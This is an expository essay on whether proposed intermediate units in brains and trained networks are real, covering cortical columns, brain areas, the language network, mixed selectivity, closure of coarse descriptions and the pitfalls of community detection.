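If columns perform a computation that all mammals need, all mammals should have them. Rats and squirrels have neurons that are highly selective for orientation but no orientation columns. In rodents, neurons with different preferences are mixed together, which Da Costa and Martin compare to a spilled box of Smarties. So a brain can compute orientation without grouping neurons by the orientation they prefer.

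Ocular dominance stripes vary even within a species. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined had none, and some others had them in only part of V1, though their vision was intact. Primate species with and without the stripes have similar visual abilities. Barrels are also inconsistent across species. Cats and raccoons have whiskers but no barrels, while guinea pigs have barrels but don't sweep their whiskers back and forth to explore objects, as rats do.

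These comparisons are strong evidence against a universal column, but weaker evidence that columns do nothing in the animals that have them, since two brains can achieve the same result in different ways. An orderly map might, for instance, save wiring. Koulakov and Chklovskii proposed in 2001 that different maps minimize the length of connections under different requirements. A random mixture is efficient if each neuron must connect equally to neurons of every orientation preference, while stripes are better if neurons connect mainly to others with the same preference. This would explain the arrangement without requiring any column to do computing of its own.

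In 1992, Purves, Riddle and LaMantia had gone further, describing columnar patterns as "an incidental consequence of the rules of synapse formation" (quoted in *Möbius-strip-like columnar functional connections are revealed in somato-sensory receptive field centroids*). If they are right, a pattern can recur reliably without serving any purpose, because the same growth process keeps producing it.

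### What to do with the column

In 2005, almost fifty years after Mountcastle's paper, Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed the evidence and reported "the disappointing realization that the column may have no function". They accepted that columnar structures exist, and that a structure without a function in one species might acquire one in another. They kept the term hypercolumn for a stretch of cortex containing a full set of values for some property. But they rejected the search for a common building block and wanted neuroscientists to describe the circuits of each area separately.

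Some researchers continued the search. Rockland proposed redefining the column, but Da Costa and Martin preferred to replace it with the canonical microcircuit, a pattern of connections between types of neurons that is supposed to recur throughout the cortex. In this pattern, excitatory neurons amplify weak inputs by exciting one another, while inhibitory neurons suppress weakly active cells. The microcircuit avoids two of the column's main problems because its description doesn't specify a width, border or number of neurons, and it doesn't require neighbouring neurons to respond alike. One team used the circuit derived from cat visual cortex to model an area that controls eye movements in primates.

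The canonical microcircuit, the proposed replacement, has its own problems. Douglas and Martin (2007), who had developed the idea, acknowledged that the fundamental circuit had proved elusive, and nobody has established that one circuit is common to all mammals. It is also a different kind of proposal from the column, because it describes how types of neurons tend to connect but doesn't divide a particular brain into parts. Even neuroscientists who agreed on the whole wiring diagram could not use it to tell where one copy of the circuit ends and the next begins.

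Haueis would keep the word "column" but drop the idea that columns are the brain's building blocks. That idea requires three properties to occur together everywhere: regular sequences at the scale of hypercolumns, uniform responses at about half a millimetre, and strong vertical connections within minicolumns. But an area can have one without the others, so "column" covers several kinds of structure. Haueis proposes to retire the concept rather than eliminate it. Neuroscientists would no longer have to describe new findings in terms of columns, but they could still use what they learned from column research. In 2008, for example, researchers mapped ocular dominance and orientation in human V1 to test whether a brain scanner could resolve such fine detail. The test relied on a known pattern and didn't require hypercolumns to be units.

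Haueis and Margulies (2026) turn this into a general rule in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*. They argue that a field should retire a concept when it persistently fails to serve its central goal, even after methods have improved. Replacing it makes sense only if the goal is still worth pursuing and the new concept avoids the old one's problems. On their account, missing borders, non-columnar responses and variation between animals keep the column concept from serving its central goal, and seventy years of work haven't removed these obstacles. The rule is sensible, but it includes no criterion for how long a field should wait. Outside this debate, *From Brain Lobes to Neurons*, a recent paper on three-dimensional brain models, still introduces the column as the basic functional unit of the cortex.

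Mountcastle found that neurons along a vertical track responded alike, and he naturally inferred that they belonged to a single unit. An interpretability researcher who finds a group of artificial neurons with similar responses is in much the same position. The similarity can be real and repeatable even if the group has no boundary and does nothing as a group.

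## Brain areas, brain networks and neurons with mixed responses

The column lost support largely because nobody could find its borders. Areas have clearer borders, at least in some parts of the cortex. Neurologists have also linked areas to abilities since 1861, when Paul Broca described a patient whose only deficit after damage to one part of the left frontal lobe was that he could no longer speak fluently.

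### Four kinds of evidence for a border

Eickhoff, Constable and Yeo, in *Topographic organization of the cerebral cortex and brain cartography*, give four properties that conventionally distinguish an area from the cortex around it:

- Cell architecture is the size, density and arrangement of cells across the six layers. In V1, the primary visual cortex, one can see a white stripe without a microscope.
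- Connectivity is the pattern of long-range connections to and from other parts of the brain.
- A complete topographic map of a sensory surface, such as the retina, marks one area. A second complete map of the same surface suggests a second area.
- Function is what the neurons respond to.

Researchers measure these properties by examining cells in stained slices of dead tissue, tracing connections with substances that travel along axons, and mapping responses with electrodes in living animals. If a border were only a by-product of one method, the other methods would show a border in the same place only by chance. Suppose a strip of cortex is 20 mm long and each method draws one border on it at random. The chance that a second border falls within 1 mm of the first is about 10%, and the chance that a third does too is about 1%. Agreement is less surprising than this calculation suggests, because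 a neuron's responses depend on its connections and the properties are therefore not independent, but the border would still be a fact about the tissue.

The best evidence of agreement comes from monkeys, because researchers could study structure, function and connectivity in the same animal. Eickhoff and colleagues report that the three kinds of border generally matched. For example, tracers injected on opposite sides of an architectural border usually revealed different connections. Most of this work was on sensory and motor cortex.

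Two neighbouring auditory areas, A1 and R, each contain a map of pitch, and the order of pitches reverses where the maps meet. *Mesoscopic landscape of cortical functions revealed by through-skull wide-field optical imaging* found this reversal in a marmoset, on the anatomical border between the two areas. It also found a reversal in a map of the visual field on the border between the motion area MT and its neighbour MST.

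Areas are also more consistent across species than columns are. Rats, for example, have a V1 but no orientation columns. In *A hierarchical framework for cortical and subcortical gray-matter parcellation*, Venkadesh, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a common atlas of corresponding regions in mice, rats, marmosets, macaques and humans.

### Where the borders disagree

Outside the primary sensory areas, the criteria work less well. *Retinotopic organization of extrastriate cortex in the owl monkey* calls a visual area "a human label" for a piece of normally developed cortex. It says some proposed criteria suit V1 but need exceptions from V2 and MT onwards. One requires an area to have uniform architecture, yet the amount of myelin (the fatty insulation around axons) drops suddenly inside MT. At least six macaque brain atlases are in common use, and according to *Structure–function relationships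 across scales*, no species has a consensus atlas.

Even in primary areas, maps based on connections do not always closely match maps based on cells. *Parcellation of the primary cerebral cortices based on local connectivity profiles* divided parts of the human cortex by their connections and found that the result overlapped with cell-based maps by 77 to 80% in the motor cortex and 81 to 83% in the auditory cortex, but by only 51 to 59% in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch. *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging* reports another mismatch between the two kinds of map in the insula, a region folded deep inside the brain.

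In 2026, Hayden, Heilbronner and Yoo argued in *Nature Neuroscience* that brain areas don't deserve their central place in the field. In their view, criteria for dividing the brain, such as cell architecture and connectivity, seldom produce the same map, and the evidence that areas correspond to cognitive functions is weaker than most researchers suppose. They regard areas as one of several equally important forms of organization, including gradients, distributed networks, layers, columns and patches.

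A gradient is a property that changes continuously across the cortex. The best-known one, described in *Network hierarchy in Alzheimer's and Lewy body spectrum disorders*, ranks places by the similarity of their connections, with sensory and motor regions at one end and regions that combine many kinds of information at the other. Patches are smaller and can cross borders between areas. *A Functional Architecture of Optic Flow in the Inferior Parietal Lobule* describes patches in monkey parietal cortex, related to attention and visual motion, that cross the supposed border between two areas.

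Some functions seem to belong to several areas together. *Emergence in the brain, Part II* discusses an area in the frontal cortex and one in the parietal cortex of macaques that keep each other active while the animal remembers where to move its eyes. Hart and Huk studied the pair in 2020 and suggested treating it as a "single functional unit". Nautilus' *The Brain Might Not Function Like We Thought It Did* reports a similar finding from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, where a study found that the functional organization of the mouse prefrontal cortex followed patterns of firing across regions more than anatomical borders.

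Defenders of areas can reply that some gradients come from averaging. Suppose that in each of ten people, some property of the cortex changes abruptly at one point along the same strip, at 10 mm in one person, 11 mm in the next, and so on up to 19 mm. In the average of their brains, the property changes by a tenth of the total at each of these points, so the border looks like a gradient. *Functional hierarchy of the human neocortex across the lifespan* mentions this conflict between sharp boundaries in individuals and smooth gradients in populations. The layout of areas does differ between people, and *Precision functional mapping of the individual human brain near birth* (2026) concludes that each person's layout is largely established soon after birth.

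There is also direct evidence of borders outside the sensory cortex. *Connectivity Fingerprints* describes a comparison of connections at increasing distances from a point in the human parietal cortex. Their similarity dropped sharply, whereas it should have declined steadily with distance if the cortex had no borders there. In the macaque prefrontal cortex, where the case for areas is more contested, *Cytoarchitectonic, receptor distribution and functional connectivity analyses of the macaque frontal lobe* identified 35 areas from their cells and their receptors for chemical signals. This is good evidence that the tissue varies in an organized way, but it doesn't show that each area has a different function.

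Smooth variation and discrete areas can also be hard to tell apart. *Distinct gradients of cortical architecture capture visual representations and behavior* found that ten visual areas fall in exactly the same order along one architectural gradient as in the visual hierarchy. This order could arise whether the architecture changes continuously across the areas or is uniform within each area and changes in steps between them.

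Around the early visual areas, borders found with different receptors closely match the borders between cell types, but any one border shows up in only some of the receptors. As a compromise, Eickhoff and colleagues suggest starting from small "neurobiological atoms" and combining them differently for each kind of measurement. If cells change at 3 and 7 mm along a 10 mm strip, and receptors change at 3 and 5 mm, the strip has four atoms, with borders at 3, 5 and 7 mm. The cell map merges the middle two, while the receptor map merges the last two. This keeps all the evidence, but every new measurement can add borders, and a patch between two borders need not do anything by itself.

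The case for brain areas is therefore strong in primary sensory cortex and uneven elsewhere. Hayden and colleagues are right that one map can't serve every purpose, but it doesn't follow that the borders on all maps are arbitrary.

### Is the language network a natural kind?

If some functions belong to several areas together, a network of areas may be a better unit than a single one. The language network is among the best-studied candidates. In 2024, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev argued that it is a natural kind, meaning a grouping that exists in nature and not only in researchers' descriptions. The network consists of frontal and temporal areas, mainly in the left hemisphere. Their case depends on four properties:

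- The areas are strongly connected to one another.
- They respond to language whether a person hears it or reads it.
- Damage to them impairs language.
- They respond to language much more than to other mental work, such as arithmetic.

To find the language network in a particular person, researchers use a task called a localizer. They scan the person's brain while he or she reads or hears normal language and, for comparison, a scrambled or noisy version. They then mark the places that respond more to normal language.

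Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025) reject this account in their letter *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, to which Fedorenko and colleagues replied in the same journal. They find it implausible that the language network could understand text if someone cut it out and kept it in a vat, and they're surely right. But a part doesn't have to work alone to be a part. The pair of neurons that computes the carry in an adding network is a part of that network, even though it can't add two numbers by itself.

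Their second objection is that the method is circular, because researchers use language to select the regions and then test whether those regions are selective for language. This would be a serious mistake if both steps used the same recordings and the same comparison. Researchers can avoid it by testing the regions on separate recordings, with tasks not used to select them. For example, regions selected because they respond more to normal sentences than to scrambled ones could still respond to arithmetic, so testing them on arithmetic is not circular.

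The objection about averaging is harder to dismiss. Suppose three language tasks all activate region L, but each also activates a different second region (P, Q or R), and every active region has an activity of 1. Averaged across the tasks, L has an activity of 1 and the others have an activity of one third. A map that shows only values above one half will contain only L, although half of the activity in every task was outside it. Drijvers and colleagues argue that this is how an isolated language network appears. They say that activity spreads across the whole brain when researchers look at particular kinds of sentence structure separately. They also point out that experiments on isolated sentences leave out much of everyday language, including gestures and social context.

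Even so, L differs from the other regions in this example because every task uses it. Drijvers and colleagues' proposal includes something similar, namely auditory regions and well-connected hubs that coordinate a changing set of regions elsewhere. The two sides disagree partly about how much of what happens during a conversation counts as language.

Brain damage gives better evidence than activity here, since a region can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic. This supports the idea that the language network is a functional module, meaning a part whose removal impairs one ability and largely spares others. Other parts of the brain may still contribute to language, and neurons in the network may also respond to other things.

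### Why a brain might mix its signals

Many neurons within brain areas and networks have mixed selectivity, which means they respond to a combination of variables, such as an object's shape and colour, rather than to a single one. These neurons are harder to label, but a population of them can be more useful than one in which each neuron responds to a single variable.

Suppose an animal has to press a lever if an object is either red or round, but not both, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Let A = 1 if the object is red and B = 1 if it is round, and 0 otherwise. Neuron a has activity A and neuron b has activity B. A later neuron acts as a linear readout, responding if the weighted sum w₁a + w₂b is above a threshold θ.

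No choice of weights works. The readout must respond to an object that is only red, so w₁ > θ, and to one that is only round, so w₂ > θ. Together these give w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. The readout must not respond when neither property is present, so θ ≥ 0, or when both are, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ. But since θ ≥ 0, w₁ + w₂ > 2θ ≥ θ, which contradicts the last condition.

Adding one neuron with mixed selectivity solves the problem. Let m = ReLU(A + B − 1), which is active only for objects that are both red and round:

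| A (red) | B (round) | a | b | m | a + b − 2m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The mixing has to be nonlinear. A neuron with activity A + B also responds to both variables, but it adds nothing that the readout couldn't compute from A and B.

This flexibility can be measured by the shattering dimensionality, which is the fraction of equal two-way divisions of the objects that a linear readout can make. The four objects can be divided equally in three ways: by colour, by shape, or by XOR. A linear readout of a and b can make two of these divisions, and adding m lets it make all three, so the shattering dimensionality rises from 2/3 to 1. An animal with a high shattering dimensionality can learn a new rule by changing only the readout, while its representation of the objects stays the same.

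### Clusters across the cortex but rarely inside a region

Neuroscientists have long disputed whether neurons within a region form distinct functional groups. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* mentions earlier findings that some prefrontal neurons in rats specialized in confidence and reward. Such studies often used different animals, regions and tasks, so their results were hard to compare.

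In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (preprint 2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Posani, Wang and colleagues examined public recordings of about 14,000 neurons from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, all made during the same task. An image appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre for a drop of water. The image appeared on the left in 80% of trials in some blocks and on the right in 80% of trials in others, so the mice could learn what to expect.

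The team fitted a model that predicted each neuron's activity from eight variables: the type of block, the image's side and contrast, the mouse's choice, the outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. This gave each neuron a profile of eight numbers, or one point in an eight-dimensional space. If a region contains specialized groups of neurons, the points for its neurons should form separate clusters.

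An algorithm called k-means sorted the points into k groups, and the team chose the k that gave the best silhouette score. For each neuron, this score compares a, its average distance from the other members of its own cluster, with b, its distance from the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

For example, if a is 2 and b is 8, s is 0.75. But the average score can be high even when there are no clusters. Points spread evenly along a line have no gaps between them, yet cutting the line in half gives two "clusters" with an average score of about 0.63.

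Posani and colleagues therefore compared each region with a null model, which is artificial data without clusters. They drew the same number of points as in the real data from a single Gaussian distribution, a smooth cloud with the same average and the same correlations between variables. They ran the full clustering procedure on many such artificial datasets and counted a region as clustered only if its score was significantly higher than theirs. The comparison mattered because some groups of neurons that looked distinct in the real data also appeared in the artificial data.

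Only three regions passed: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex and one part of the primary somatosensory cortex. Even in these regions, the clusters weren't well separated. Clustering weakened from sensory to cognitive regions, with a rank correlation of −0.63 between the clustering score and a region's position in the hierarchy.

The team then pooled neurons from groups of regions that had shown no clusters individually. Clusters appeared in the somatomotor group, which covers touch and movement, and in the medial group, with scores about 7 and 5 standard deviations above the null model. The prefrontal and lateral groups still had none, but clusters did appear when the team pooled all the unclustered regions. Posani (2026), in *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*, calls the structure "scale-dependent".

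Structure can exist at one scale and be absent at the next one down. Suppose the neurons in one region respond to whisker movement with strengths scattered between −2 and 2, and those in another region with strengths between 4 and 8, with no subgroups in either region. Pooling the neurons gives two clusters, one for each region, with a gap between 2 and 4. In *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Posani compares this to a map of voters, which shows clear regional patterns from a distance and a mixture of opinions close up.

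Pooling also provides more neurons, which makes weak clusters easier to detect. That alone doesn't seem to explain the result, since two of the pooled groups still failed to show clusters. The lack of clusters within regions is less certain. The model accounted for only about 16% of the variation in a typical neuron's activity, so imprecise profiles may have hidden some real clusters. The mice had also practised one simple task very thoroughly. Posani and colleagues note that artificial networks need clusters only when trained on complex tasks, and suggest that a more demanding experiment might reveal more clusters.

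Clusters limit the number of dimensions in which a population can represent the conditions of a task. If all the neurons in a cluster respond identically, k clusters carry no more information than k neurons. Posani and colleagues derived an upper limit for less perfect clusters:

PRₘₐₓ = Mk(1 + σ²)² / (1 + M + k(1 + σ²)²)

The participation ratio (PR) measures how many dimensions the activity spreads across. M is the number of conditions the population distinguishes, and σ is the diversity of neurons within a cluster. With 16 conditions and three clusters of identical neurons (σ = 0), the limit is 2.4. It rises to about 6.6 if the neurons within each cluster are more diverse (σ = 1). In the recordings, PR was higher in cognitive regions, where clustering was weaker.

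The team also tested how flexibly a linear readout could use the activity. For each region, they divided the conditions it distinguished into two groups in up to 200 random ways and checked whether a readout could tell the groups apart with at least 65% accuracy. It succeeded for more than about 90% of the divisions in almost every region, including the three clustered ones, because neurons in the same cluster still differed from one another. A brain can therefore have some specialized groups of neurons and keep most of the flexibility of a mixed code.

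### Single neurons and populations

In 2021, David Barack and John Krakauer described two views of how the brain gives rise to cognition. The first, which they named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition by what individual neurons compute and how they connect. The second, which they named after the physicist John Hopfield, explains it by how the activity of a whole population of neurons moves through activity space. On this view, neurons make the activity possible, but what any one of them responds to may explain little.

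The XOR example fits both views when the neurons are a, b and m, because each has an obvious label. The neurons could instead be p = a + m, q = b + m and r = a + b.

| A (red) | B (round) | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

None of these neurons represents colour alone or shape alone, but (p − q + r)/2 equals A, (q − p + r)/2 equals B, and 2r − p − q equals A XOR B. The population still holds the same information, and a linear readout can recover all of it exactly.

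Stefano Fusi, one of the senior researchers on the mouse study, told Columbia's Zuckerman Institute that neuroscientists spent decades looking at one neuron at a time and "discarding all neurons whose responses could not be understood". Someone who did that here would discard the whole population. Silencing neurons one by one would be no more informative. Each of p, q and r contributes to all three readouts, so losing any of them would disturb colour, shape and XOR together. The variables are still separate, but as directions in the space of activity rather than as sets of neurons.

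## What would show that an intermediate unit exists

The history of the cortical column shows that reliable measurements are not enough to establish that a unit exists. Philosophers have proposed several standards for calling a pattern real, and researchers can turn some of these standards into tests for a trained network.

### Three philosophical positions

William Wimsatt's standard is robustness, and Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, described how scientists "triangulate" on an object by detecting it in several ways. Wimsatt counts a thing as robust if people can detect, measure, derive or produce it by a variety of independent means, as Corfield (2008) explains in *Mathematical Robustness*. Corfield's example is the moons of Jupiter, which were still in doubt when Galileo invited other astronomers to look through his telescope. The lenses could have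 produced the spots of light, and a second look through the same lenses would not have ruled that out.

The reason for this standard is that agreement would otherwise be a strange coincidence. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* discusses a famous case in which several methods of measuring Avogadro's number gave the same result. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought this would be a miracle if matter were not made of atoms and molecules. But the argument is weaker when the methods are less independent. Two clustering programs that start from the same table of correlations will both find a false group if an error in the recordings put it there.

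Daniel Dennett's 1991 essay *Real Patterns* proposes a different standard, under which a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than a complete list. One of Dennett's examples is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Five live cells in the right arrangement form a "glider", which moves one square diagonally every four steps. One can predict its position after 400 steps by applying the rule to every cell 400 times or by moving the glider 100 squares diagonally. The shortcut fails if the glider hits something, but Dennett accepts some errors in exchange for a prediction that takes much less computation.

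The steady rotation of preferred orientation is a real pattern by Dennett's standard, because describing it takes far less space than listing every neuron's preference. But this description includes no borders between hypercolumns, and adding them would make it longer without improving its predictions.

Pluralists hold that one system can have several correct divisions, each suited to a purpose. *Different approaches to community detection* (Rosvall, Delvenne and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar point about networks of all kinds, which people divide for different reasons. A chip designer may want to cut as few wires as possible, while a sociologist may want to group people who play similar roles, even if they never meet. Both divisions can be correct, but not every division is, because for the designer's purpose a cut through 50 wires is worse than a cut through five.

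### When fine detail adds nothing

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, worked out mathematically when a coarse description is complete. Their model is software: a program that computes c = a + b gives the same answer whatever the individual electrons in the computer are doing. In general, a coarse description is closed if knowing the fine detail would not improve predictions of its future. Let X be the detailed state of a system and Z the coarse state, which one can always work out from X. Closure then requires:

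I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

A small Markov chain makes this concrete. A Markov chain is a system that moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. This one has three states:

| Current state | Next is a | Next is b | Next is c |
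|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Suppose an observer can't tell a from b and calls both A. From either state, the probability of moving to c is 0.2, so learning which one the system is in would not improve the observer's prediction. This means a and b can be lumped together, and the coarse chain has two states, A and c. A leads to c with probability 0.2, and c leads to A with probability 0.6.

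If the second row becomes 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the probability of moving to c is still 0.2 from a but 0.6 from b. In the long run, the system spends equal time in a and b, so an observer who sees only A has to predict 0.4, which is wrong in both cases. As Rosas and colleagues show, a and b can be lumped together only if they have the same probability of leading to c.

Rosas and colleagues also prove that if a description is complete for prediction, it is complete for control. In the first chain, someone who can choose only between A and c has as much influence over the later sequence of A's and c's as someone who can choose the exact state. The proof assumes that X includes everything relevant and that interventions leave the transition probabilities unchanged. The review *Emergence* (2025) questions how closure relates to the idea that emergent things are novel, but a unit in a network can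 be useful without being novel in that sense.

Closure can also be trivial. Rosas and colleagues describe a chain with four states, in which 1 and 3 lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, while 2 and 4 lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If an observer groups 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, the sequence of groups looks like tosses of a fair coin, but the exact state determines the next group. Grouping 1 with 3 and 2 with 4 also gives a fair coin, but knowing the exact state doesn't help predict the next group. This second grouping is closed only because there is nothing to predict. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that pure noise is closed and treat such cases as computationally trivial, so a proposed unit needs some predictive power as well as closure.

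Closure doesn't imply a boundary either. In the earlier example with two pairs of nodes, the equation for the two averages contains no other variables as long as the links between the pairs are equal, however strong they are. This holds even at a coupling of 1, when the pairs are no longer distinct.

A closed description may also involve every neuron. Rosas and colleagues examine the Hopfield network, a simple model of memory that stores several patterns of activity in the connections between its neurons. Each stored pattern has a score for how well the current activity matches it. The current scores are enough to predict the next ones as well as possible, even though each score is an average over the whole network.

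This theory is about systems that change over time. The nearest equivalent for a trained network is to compare how well a coarse description of one layer predicts something in a later layer with how well the first layer's full activity predicts it. The carry in the adding network is a good coarse description by this measure. If one knows the tens digits and that the carry is 1, learning whether the ones digits added up to 12 or 17 doesn't help predict the tens digit of the answer. Few groups in a large network will be exactly closed, but researchers can try to measure how far they are from it. Rosas and colleagues warn that such estimates are difficult for large systems.

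### Five tests

These ideas, together with Simon's criterion and Craver's account of components, suggest five tests for a proposed unit.

| Test | What a unit should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Its internal links are stronger, compared with its outside links, than those of groups the same procedure finds in a null model | Randomized networks contain groups with equally strong boundaries |
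| Recurrence | A matching group forms in other training runs and in other models with similar training | The group appears in only one run |
| Agreement | Methods with different data and assumptions find roughly the same group | The methods disagree, or agree only because they share data or assumptions |
| Selective effect | Disabling it harms one ability much more than others, and more than disabling a random group of the same size does | All abilities decline together, or random groups matter as much |
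| Predictive gain | Treating it as one thing predicts new cases almost as well as the full detail, and better than an equally simple description without it | The fine detail improves predictions a great deal, or an arbitrary grouping works as well |

To apply the recurrence test, researchers have to match groups between networks by what the groups respond to or affect, because the order of neurons is arbitrary. Even a group that recurs reliably may have no function, as Purves and colleagues suggested for columnar patterns in the cortex.

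A real part can fail some of these tests. The two neurons that compute a carry in the adding network pass the tests of selective effect and predictive gain, but they fail the boundary test because they are in the same layer and have no connection to each other. A part can also fail the test of selective effect if another part takes over its function. Even a double dissociation has limits as evidence.

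Which tests matter therefore depends on the claim. Researchers have to show a boundary to establish a structural module and a selective effect to establish a functional one. The claim that a group acts as one thing depends most on predictive gain. A group that passed all five tests would be a unit by almost anyone's standard.

### How analysis manufactures modules

Much of what scientists know about false boundaries comes from community detection, the search for groups in networks such as friendships or metabolism. Fortunato (2009), in *Community detection in graphs*, describes a community as a cluster with many links inside it and comparatively few to other clusters. Fortunato and Hric (2016), in *Community detection in networks*, call the task "an ill-defined problem" because researchers have no common, exact definition of a community and no agreed way to check the results.

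Many methods look for the division with the highest modularity, Q:

Q = Σ [e/E − (d/2E)²]

The sum is over all groups. E is the number of links in the whole network and e is the number inside the group. Every link has two ends, and d is the number of link ends attached to the group's nodes. If someone cut all the links in half and rejoined the ends at random, a fraction of about (d/2E)² of the links would fall inside the group. Q is therefore the share of links inside groups minus the share expected by chance.

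Two triangles joined by one link have seven links in total, and each triangle has three internal links and seven link ends. Making each triangle a group, as most people would, gives the highest value, Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] ≈ 0.36. Moving one of the two linking nodes into the other group reduces Q to about 0.12, and putting all six nodes in one group reduces it to 0.

A program that searches through many divisions and keeps the best can find a high Q even in a network with no groups. Suppose 20 nodes have 30 links placed at random. There are 92,378 ways to split the nodes into two groups of ten. An average split has about 14 links inside the groups and a Q close to zero. But about seven of the splits, on average, will have at least 24 links inside, which gives a Q of about 0.3, almost as high as for the two triangles. Guimerà and colleagues showed in 2004 that random networks can have high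 modularity.

The chance term in Q doesn't prevent this, because it gives the expected value for one division chosen in advance, whereas the program reports the best of thousands. A fair null model has to be searched the same way, as the artificial data were in Posani and colleagues' study of mouse neurons. For a trained network, one option is to shuffle the weights and search again.

Another problem is that many different divisions can be almost equally good. In a ring of 100 nodes, each linked only to its two neighbours, cutting the ring into ten stretches of ten nodes gives the highest possible Q, 0.8. All the nodes are alike, so shifting every border by one node in the same direction gives the same Q. If each border can stay where it is or move one node either way, there are 59,049 divisions, all with a Q of at least 0.796. A program that prints only the best one would make its borders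 look much more definite than they are. Hypercolumn borders are arbitrary for the same reason, since they too can be shifted without making the division worse. Good and colleagues showed in 2010 that realistic networks can also have an enormous number of very different divisions with a Q close to the maximum.

Modularity can also hide real groups. Merging two groups with l links between them changes Q by:

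l/E − d₁d₂/(2E²)

If there is only one link between them, merging them raises Q whenever d₁d₂ is less than 2E. Two groups of equal size will therefore merge if each has fewer than √(2E) link ends. Fortunato and Barthélemy described this resolution limit in 2007. For example, take groups of five nodes in which every node has a link to every other, and arrange the groups in a ring with one link between neighbours:

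| Number of groups in the ring | Q with the groups separate | Q with neighbouring groups merged in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 30 | 0.876 | 0.888 |

With ten groups, the correct division has the highest Q. With 30, merging the groups in pairs gives a higher Q, although no group has changed internally. So the smallest groups the method can find depend on the size of the rest of the network. Some versions of Q include a setting for the preferred group size, but the analyst has to choose it.

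A better formula wouldn't solve everything, because the links of a network don't determine a single correct division. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) proved this in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, and the reason is that different processes can produce the same links. For example, four people might form a ring in which A knows B, B knows C, C knows D and D knows A. A and C could belong to one team and B and D to another, with people knowing everyone on the other team but nobody on their own. The same four links could also arise if A and B were one couple and C and D another, and each person knew their partner and one person from the other couple.

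Peel and colleagues' main example is a karate club whose 34 members split into two factions after a dispute. Researchers often treat the factions as the correct answer when they test a method on the club's friendship network. A standard statistical model, in which the chance of a link depends only on the two people's groups, instead favours a division into leaders and followers. A version that allows for some members having more friends comes closer to the factions. Both divisions reflect real features of the club, as a pluralist would expect.

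Peel and colleagues also proved a "no free lunch" theorem that all community detection methods have the same accuracy when averaged over every possible problem, though one method can still be best for a particular kind of network. *Evaluating Overfit and Underfit in Models of Network Community Structure* (2018) concludes that any method therefore gains accuracy on some networks by losing it on others, and compares how far 16 methods err toward finding too much or too little structure.

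These limits affect the agreement test too. *Community detection in networks* (2014) compared communities found from links with known groups of nodes and questioned whether links alone can reveal the nodes' other properties. But Peel and colleagues list several possible reasons for a mismatch: the known groups may be unrelated to the links, they may reflect a different aspect of the network, the network may have no communities, or the method may have failed. So if clusters in a model's wiring don't match groups of neurons with a shared function, either kind of group could still be real.

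### Describing a network and explaining it

Peixoto (2021) separates community detection methods into two kinds. Descriptive methods find a division that has some desired property, such as a high Q. Inferential methods estimate how the network formed and try to separate structure from randomness. Peixoto illustrates the difference with a photograph of a hill on Mars that looks like a face, where "face" describes the picture well but is a bad explanation of how the hill formed.

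Peixoto suggests asking whether the conclusion would change if the network turned out to be completely random. It wouldn't for an engineer who is dividing computing work between two machines to minimize traffic between them, because a lucky split of a random network still serves that purpose. It would change for a researcher who claims that training created two modules, so that researcher needs an inferential method.

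Many inferential methods rely on compression, which makes them close relatives of Dennett's standard. The important step is to include the cost of describing the groups themselves. For the network of 20 nodes and 30 links, one can compare three descriptions:

| Description | Bits for the links | Bits for the groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 115.9 | 0 | 115.9 |
| Two groups, with 24 of the 30 links inside them | 102.1 | 21.4 | 123.5 |
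| Two groups, with 29 of the 30 links inside them | 84.8 | 21.4 | 106.2 |

The bits for the groups specify which of the 92,378 splits to use and how many links fall inside the groups. The bits that specify the split act as a penalty for having had so many to choose from. In the second row, the lucky split shortens the list of links, but by fewer bits than it takes to describe the groups. In the third, the groups are much more clearly separated, and describing them shortens the whole description by almost ten bits.

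Inferential methods still depend on their assumptions. The two statistical models of the karate club are both inferential, but they divide it differently. But Peixoto is right that claims about how a network is organized need inferential evidence, which a high Q doesn't provide.

### Several explanations for one network

Researchers who study trained networks can record and change every activation, an advantage over those who study friendships or brains. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this access leaves only one possible explanation, using exhaustive search in networks small enough to allow it.

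One of the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR (one input or the other, but not both). They tested every circuit that could be made by removing neurons and connections from it, and 85 still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and found an average of about 536 consistent readings per circuit.

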